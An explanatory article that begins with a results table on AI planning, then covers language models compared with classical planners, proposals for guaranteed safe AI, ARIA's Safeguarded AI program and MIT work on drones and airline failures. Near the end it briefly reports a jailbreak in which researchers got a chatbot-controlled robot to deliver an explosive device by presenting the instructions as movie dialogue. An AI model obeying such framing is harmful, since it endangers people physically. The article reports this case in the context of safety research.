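| VLMFP, six 2D puzzles | 70.0% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o writing PDDL without revision, same puzzles | 30.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 reasoning and planning alone, same puzzles | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| VLMFP, 3D assembly | 92.4% | 85.9% |
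| VLMFP, 3D multi-robot task | 80.3% | 73.6% |

MIT's comparison of "about 70 percent" with 30% is for puzzles in familiar styles. VLMFP did better on the 3D tasks than on the 2D ones, but the researchers trained the small model on another 100,000 examples for each 3D task, so the result doesn't show that skills learned on flat grids carried over.

The 2D results are far less reliable than the planning software that reads the files. Fan said of this work that "there is still a long way to go." She expects that generative models could eventually act as agents that use tools to solve much harder problems, but she asked "what does it mean to have the right tools" and how to incorporate them. CodeSteer, another project from her lab, addresses part of this. REALM describes it as a "smart coach" that helps language models switch between text and code.

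### Whether better models still need a solver

Hao's first two papers start from the premise that language models are bad at solving complex planning problems. Even when Hao and her coauthors gave o1-preview the exact mathematical definition of the coffee problem in 2024, its score rose only from 25.9% to 34.2%.

The premise is now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models without tools on 360 newly generated planning tasks in PDDL. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, solved 245. The best conventional planner, limited to 30 minutes per task, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5 had solved none. Some of the models' valid plans were hundreds of steps long.

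Gemini's success didn't depend on familiar words either. It still solved 231 tasks after the researchers replaced every name in them with a random string. Its results varied by category, though. It solved all 45 tasks in one, where the best conventional planner solved 30, but only 16 of 45 in another, where that planner solved 31.

Fan's approach offers a good reply to the suggestion that the model do the planning itself, which is that people can trust a checked plan without trusting the model that produced it. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a validator, a program that checks that each action is allowed and that the last one reaches the goal.

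But this is an argument for a checker, which is much simpler than a solver. If a model can find valid plans, a company may need only the checker. A solver is still useful when the company wants to know that no cheaper plan exists, or that no plan exists at all, because checking one plan can't prove either. For the café, the one-line proof is that the cost is 200 + y and y can't be negative. A language model could write proofs like this for a program to check, so the solver may not be essential here either.

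Conventional planners also need less computing power for now. In Corrêa's comparison, they ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds, while the language models needed clusters of graphics processors. The language models also couldn't guarantee the shortest plan, and Corrêa and colleagues write that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage there.

Neither a solver nor a checker can fix a badly stated problem. Corrêa's models received their tasks already written in PDDL, so the study tested how well they could solve problems, not how well they could formulate them. GPT-5 solved a third of the tasks in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. In Hao's study, it had to work from pictures and solved only about 15% of Sokoban puzzles in familiar styles, on grids no larger than eight by eight. The tests differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that understanding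 the situation had become a bigger obstacle than finding the plan.

That is a reason to use language models and exact tools together, whichever of them does the search. Google Research's *Optimizing LLM-based trip planning* describes a similar division of labor, in which a language model interprets preferences that are hard to quantify and an optimization algorithm handles constraints such as budgets and opening hours.

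Some constraints reach neither the language model nor the solver. Ullman (2026), in *Using AI to plan your trip?*, imagines an AI itinerary that allows a traveler one hour to get from a hotel in St. George, Utah, to the start of a hike in Zion National Park. The drive to the visitor center takes the full hour, and in shuttle season the traveler must then park and take a bus to the trail. A checker given only the drive time would approve the plan. Michelle Jensen, a travel expert whom Ullman interviewed, looked up the opening days of attractions in Hawaii herself before asking Claude to fit them into a schedule, and she checked the schedule afterward.

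## Fan's program and proposals for guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a drone team covers one kind of machine doing one job. Some researchers want proofs for AI systems in general, including systems more capable than people. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named this approach and set out its requirements in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Its coauthors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who have all warned that advanced AI may threaten human survival.

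Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made the stronger claim, in *Provably safe systems*, that provable safety is the only path to advanced AI that people can control. Neither paper cites Fan. She makes her case about robots and planners, and doesn't compare her program with theirs.

### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It also needs a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

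The verifier may prove that failure is impossible, or it may only put an upper limit on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how doubts about the world model affect the result. Suppose a verifier proves that a system is safe for n steps, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The real system is then safe with a probability of at least

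(1 − ε)ⁿ

A controller that acts 50 times a second takes 30,000 steps in a ten-minute flight. If ε is one in a million, the formula gives about 97%. The real figure could be much higher, since most errors in the model wouldn't cause a crash, but the proof guarantees only about 97%.

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and standardized testing is level 2. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can work out what share of possible situations it hasn't covered yet. At level 10, the verifier produces a proof short enough for people to read and check.

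### The claim that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful hostile AI may find it.

But the theorem is about whether a proof exists, and a safe system might have a proof too long for anybody to find. The axioms must also describe the real machine correctly. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe without an explicit proof, but they argue that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary could fake. That is a good reason to want proofs when facing an intelligent opponent. It matters less for Fan's drones, which have to handle disturbances such as wind that aren't designed to exploit an engineer's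 oversights.

Tegmark and Omohundro also differ from Fan on what should control the machine. Her lab leaves a neural network in control and tries to certify its behavior. They expect that powerful, provably safe programs mostly won't be neural networks, because the networks look too messy to verify. They want AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. Special chips would run only code that has a proof.

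In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes doing this for a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned the network into Python code, and his team proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. He calls it a toy example but still thinks it supports a ban on artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans drugs without them.

### How well a drone controller fits

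The three parts fit a drone controller well. The world model is the drone's equations of motion, the specification requires that no two drones come within a meter of each other, and the verifier checks the certificate's condition. Dalrymple and colleagues describe writing specifications as "routine" in automated controller design, and their examples include avoiding collisions and keeping drones in a safe region.

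The drone work lacks a verifier, because Fan's lab checked its learned certificate only at sampled states. Such checking is still testing and falls well below level 8. The other two parts, the world model and the safety specification, become harder to supply once the drone leaves the lab.

Perception is one reason. In the Crazyflie tests, a tracking system told the controller where the drones were, but a delivery drone has to work out what is around it from its own sensors. No one has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing the specification for the whole machine, so that it can forbid hitting a person and doesn't have to define correct pedestrian detection. This makes the specification easier to write, but engineers still have to measure the detector's errors, as they do for Mitra's perception contracts.

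Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviors and requiring the proof to cover all of them. The SANDO planner similarly assumes only a top speed for each obstacle.

This can make a robot very cautious. If a person may lunge in any direction at 2 m/s and the robot needs half a second to stop, the robot must stay more than a meter away, so it could never hand anyone a cup of tea.

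One of the paper's examples is a household robot that cleans, tidies and brings things to people without harming them. The description of the proposed world model covers the layouts of homes, the tasks and the robot's limits, but leaves out the people, who are the hardest part to model.

"Harm" is also hard to specify. Under the definition in the paper's appendix, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. This works for a drone that hits someone when it could have hovered. It is harder to apply when a chatbot advises a user to leave a job and the user is poorer but happier a year later, because somebody has to choose the default and decide how much the happiness counts. Engineers could replace harm with something measurable, such as income, but a capable system might then protect the user's income while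 damaging the rest of the user's life.

### Diagnosing an airline's collapse

Engineers sometimes have no trusted world model. Fan's lab faced this problem when it studied the collapse of Southwest Airlines' schedule in December 2022. The trouble began with winter weather around Denver on December 21. In ten days, Southwest canceled more than 16,000 flights and stranded over two million passengers.

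In MIT's *Learning how to predict rare kinds of failures* (2025), Fan contrasts Southwest Airlines with robotics, her usual subject. "We have access to a model in the robotics world," she says, because researchers understand the physics. Southwest's scheduling system was proprietary, and her team had little more than public arrival and departure times.

In *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows* (2025), Dawson, Li and colleagues, with Fan as senior author, worked backward from those times. They first built a queuing model of the network. Given the schedule, travel times, runway delays and number of spare aircraft at each airport overnight, the model predicts when flights leave and arrive. They then looked for values of the hidden quantities that would explain the actual departure and arrival times.

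Many different values could explain a few bad days, so the method estimates a probability distribution over them. It uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, into a complicated one. With so little data, a flexible network may fit chance details of those days, but if engineers force it to stay close to normal operations, it may fail to capture what went wrong.

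The team's tool, CalNF, deals with this in several steps:

1. It makes five random resamples of the crisis days. One resample might include a day twice and leave another out.
2. It trains one network on all five resamples and on the normal days, with a label telling the network which set it is looking at. The normal days get a label of all zeros.
3. It penalizes the network when its estimates for the five resamples disagree.
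4. It searches for the label that best fits all the crisis days together, and alternates this search with further training of the network.

The label is only five numbers, so the final search can fit little noise. The normal days also help because the same network has to fit them. The team proved that the estimates for the crisis and for normal days can differ by at most L times the length of the label vector, where L limits how fast the network's output changes with the label. This theorem is about the learning method and doesn't show that either estimate is correct.

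MIT contrasts several days of crisis data with years of normal operations, but the paper's model of the four busiest airports was trained on four crisis days and only nine normal days. On crisis days held out from training, CalNF scored better on average than the alternatives, but its lead over the best alternative was about as large as the variation between its own training runs.

The results confirmed that flights took longer to depart from Denver, Chicago Midway and Dallas Love Field, which all had severe cold, but not from Las Vegas. A larger model of ten airports showed no detectable change in the distribution of aircraft on the first day, followed by growing aircraft shortages at Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix over the next three days.

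Las Vegas and Phoenix had no severe weather, but nearly half the aircraft bound for them passed through Denver or Midway. Charles Dawson, the lead author, gives the example of a plane that starts in California, flies to Denver and ends the day in Las Vegas. If a storm hits Denver, Las Vegas is a plane short the next morning. Southwest eventually canceled up to 77% of its flights while it reset the network, partly by flying empty planes between airports.

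This diagnosis is plausible, and Dawson and colleagues call it only a "possible causal mechanism." Southwest doesn't publish where its aircraft are, so the team couldn't compare the inferred shortages with the real ones. The hidden quantities also don't include crews, although the pilots' association blamed poor crew management. With this model, a plane without a pilot might be hard to distinguish from a missing plane.

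A proof would have to cover storms that haven't happened yet. It would need a trusted model of the scheduling system and the dispatchers, and a specification such as "one closed airport never causes more than 5% of flights elsewhere to be canceled." CalNF provides neither, and the authors say it doesn't estimate the risk of failure. According to MIT, the team found the reserves were a "leading indicator" of the crisis. One crisis can suggest such an indicator, but measuring how often it gives a false alarm requires data from many normal and abnormal weeks.

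Still, CalNF could help engineers build a world model where none exists. Dawson and colleagues suggest using what it learned to simulate bad weeks and test new recovery plans. An airline could also compare the simulated shortages with its own records, which the researchers couldn't do.

### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that mathematical proofs can establish much about AI acting in the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be inaccurate.

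They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be predicting the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might try. An AI's ability to predict the world also doesn't give people a model they can inspect.

Current physics is accurate enough for today's machines, so future revisions to it are probably the least of the problems for a proof, although *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that they could make one irrelevant. Engineers lack knowledge of particular things, such as how slippery a floor is. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that even with perfect physics, no one could determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

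The proposal looks most ambitious in biology, where one example is an AI system that verifies that a DNA sequence has an acceptably low risk of harmful uses. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for feedback on their paper, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology." The paper also suggests a synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. This seems much more feasible because the machine could compare each order with a list, although the list wouldn't include new pathogens.

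Another dispute is about how much the advocates promise. One critic accused them of believing they could guarantee failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British program described below, replied that the 2024 paper allows specifications that include probabilities of harm. He is right about that paper, but Tegmark and Omohundro write about AI that can't do what is "provably impossible," so the critic didn't invent the stronger claim.

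Nora Ammann, another of Dalrymple's coauthors, answered critics in her post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One commenter on the post argues that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if people really had a guarantee, but the proof depends on the world model, and monitoring can show when that model is wrong. For example, it could show an engineer that a drone's brakes are weaker than the model assumes before the drone hits a wall.

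Another commenter on the post asks how anyone could produce a model of human psychology that safely covers everything people might do. This question is harder to answer because, while an engineer can put a limit on how fast a pedestrian moves, nobody knows a similar limit on what a persuasive message could get someone to do.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI program

The largest test of these ideas, *Safeguarded AI*, has moved away from robots. It is a £59 million program run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, who led the 2024 paper, launched it to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

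In late 2025 the agency canceled a funding round for specialized machine learning. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have selected no teams, because he now expected many of the needed AI capabilities to arrive anyway. The program moved £18 million from this work to tools for modeling and verification.

Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple has become an adviser. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and on Android code. ARIA dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems, though existing projects will run to completion. The program ends in late 2027.

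Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because software is much easier to model than a street. The code defines precisely what the software does, though engineers still have to specify what it should do. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof. seL4 held up against sustained attacks by testers, including when it ran on a helicopter. Such proofs still have limits, since attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical flaws in the hardware.

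Ammann still hopes to extend her plan to robots and aircraft, and it includes barrier functions and neural certificates like those from Fan's lab. AI would do the hard work of finding a certificate, and a small, trusted program would check it. This could help Fan's drone work, which lacks a verifier. But the drones collided in simulation, so an AI might well find states where the certificate fails instead of a proof that it holds.

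Safety proofs will still need a good model when they become easier to produce. Ammann writes that, as this happens, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions." For a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, one of the program's teams interviewed more than 80 people in the industry to help build its models. AI can do part of this work, such as drafting specifications and finding cases where two drafts disagree. But it can't supply missing data about a battery, and people still have to decide how much risk they will accept.

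### Robots that run on language models

Companies are already putting AI models in robots without such proofs. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the semantic, physical and operational safeguards for robots that use its Gemini models to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard has to get through all the slices to cause an accident. With Gemini Robotics 1.5, a robot can detect a person entering its work area and is meant to stop, but the company warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system."

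The value of the slices depends on whether they fail independently. If three safeguards each miss one hazard in 100, and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss one in a million. But if all three rely on the same vision model, and it overlooks a child behind a sofa, they fail together, so the combined miss rate could be as high as one in 100. DeepMind's page gives no figures for how often each safeguard fails or how often they fail together.

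Researchers at Penn, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford also want several layers of protection. According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), their *Science Robotics* paper recommends explicit rules for the AI model, safety checks at several stages and training data that includes information about safety. They are concerned partly because people can trick language models. In one case, researchers persuaded a chatbot controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device by presenting their instructions as movie dialogue.

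A barrier function wouldn't have stopped that robot, because it could have carried the bomb across a room without touching anyone and still met its no-collision specification. Rules about harmful requests might have stopped it, but they wouldn't help a robot brake in time when a person steps in front of it. A robot that takes instructions from strangers needs both kinds of protection, and a safety filter could be one of the physical layers.

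George Pappas, the paper's senior author, gives an example that falls between the two. A robot can safely pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand. An engineer could specify that the robot must not pour when a hand is under the spout, and might even prove that the arm always stops in time, but the robot would still have to recognize the hand.
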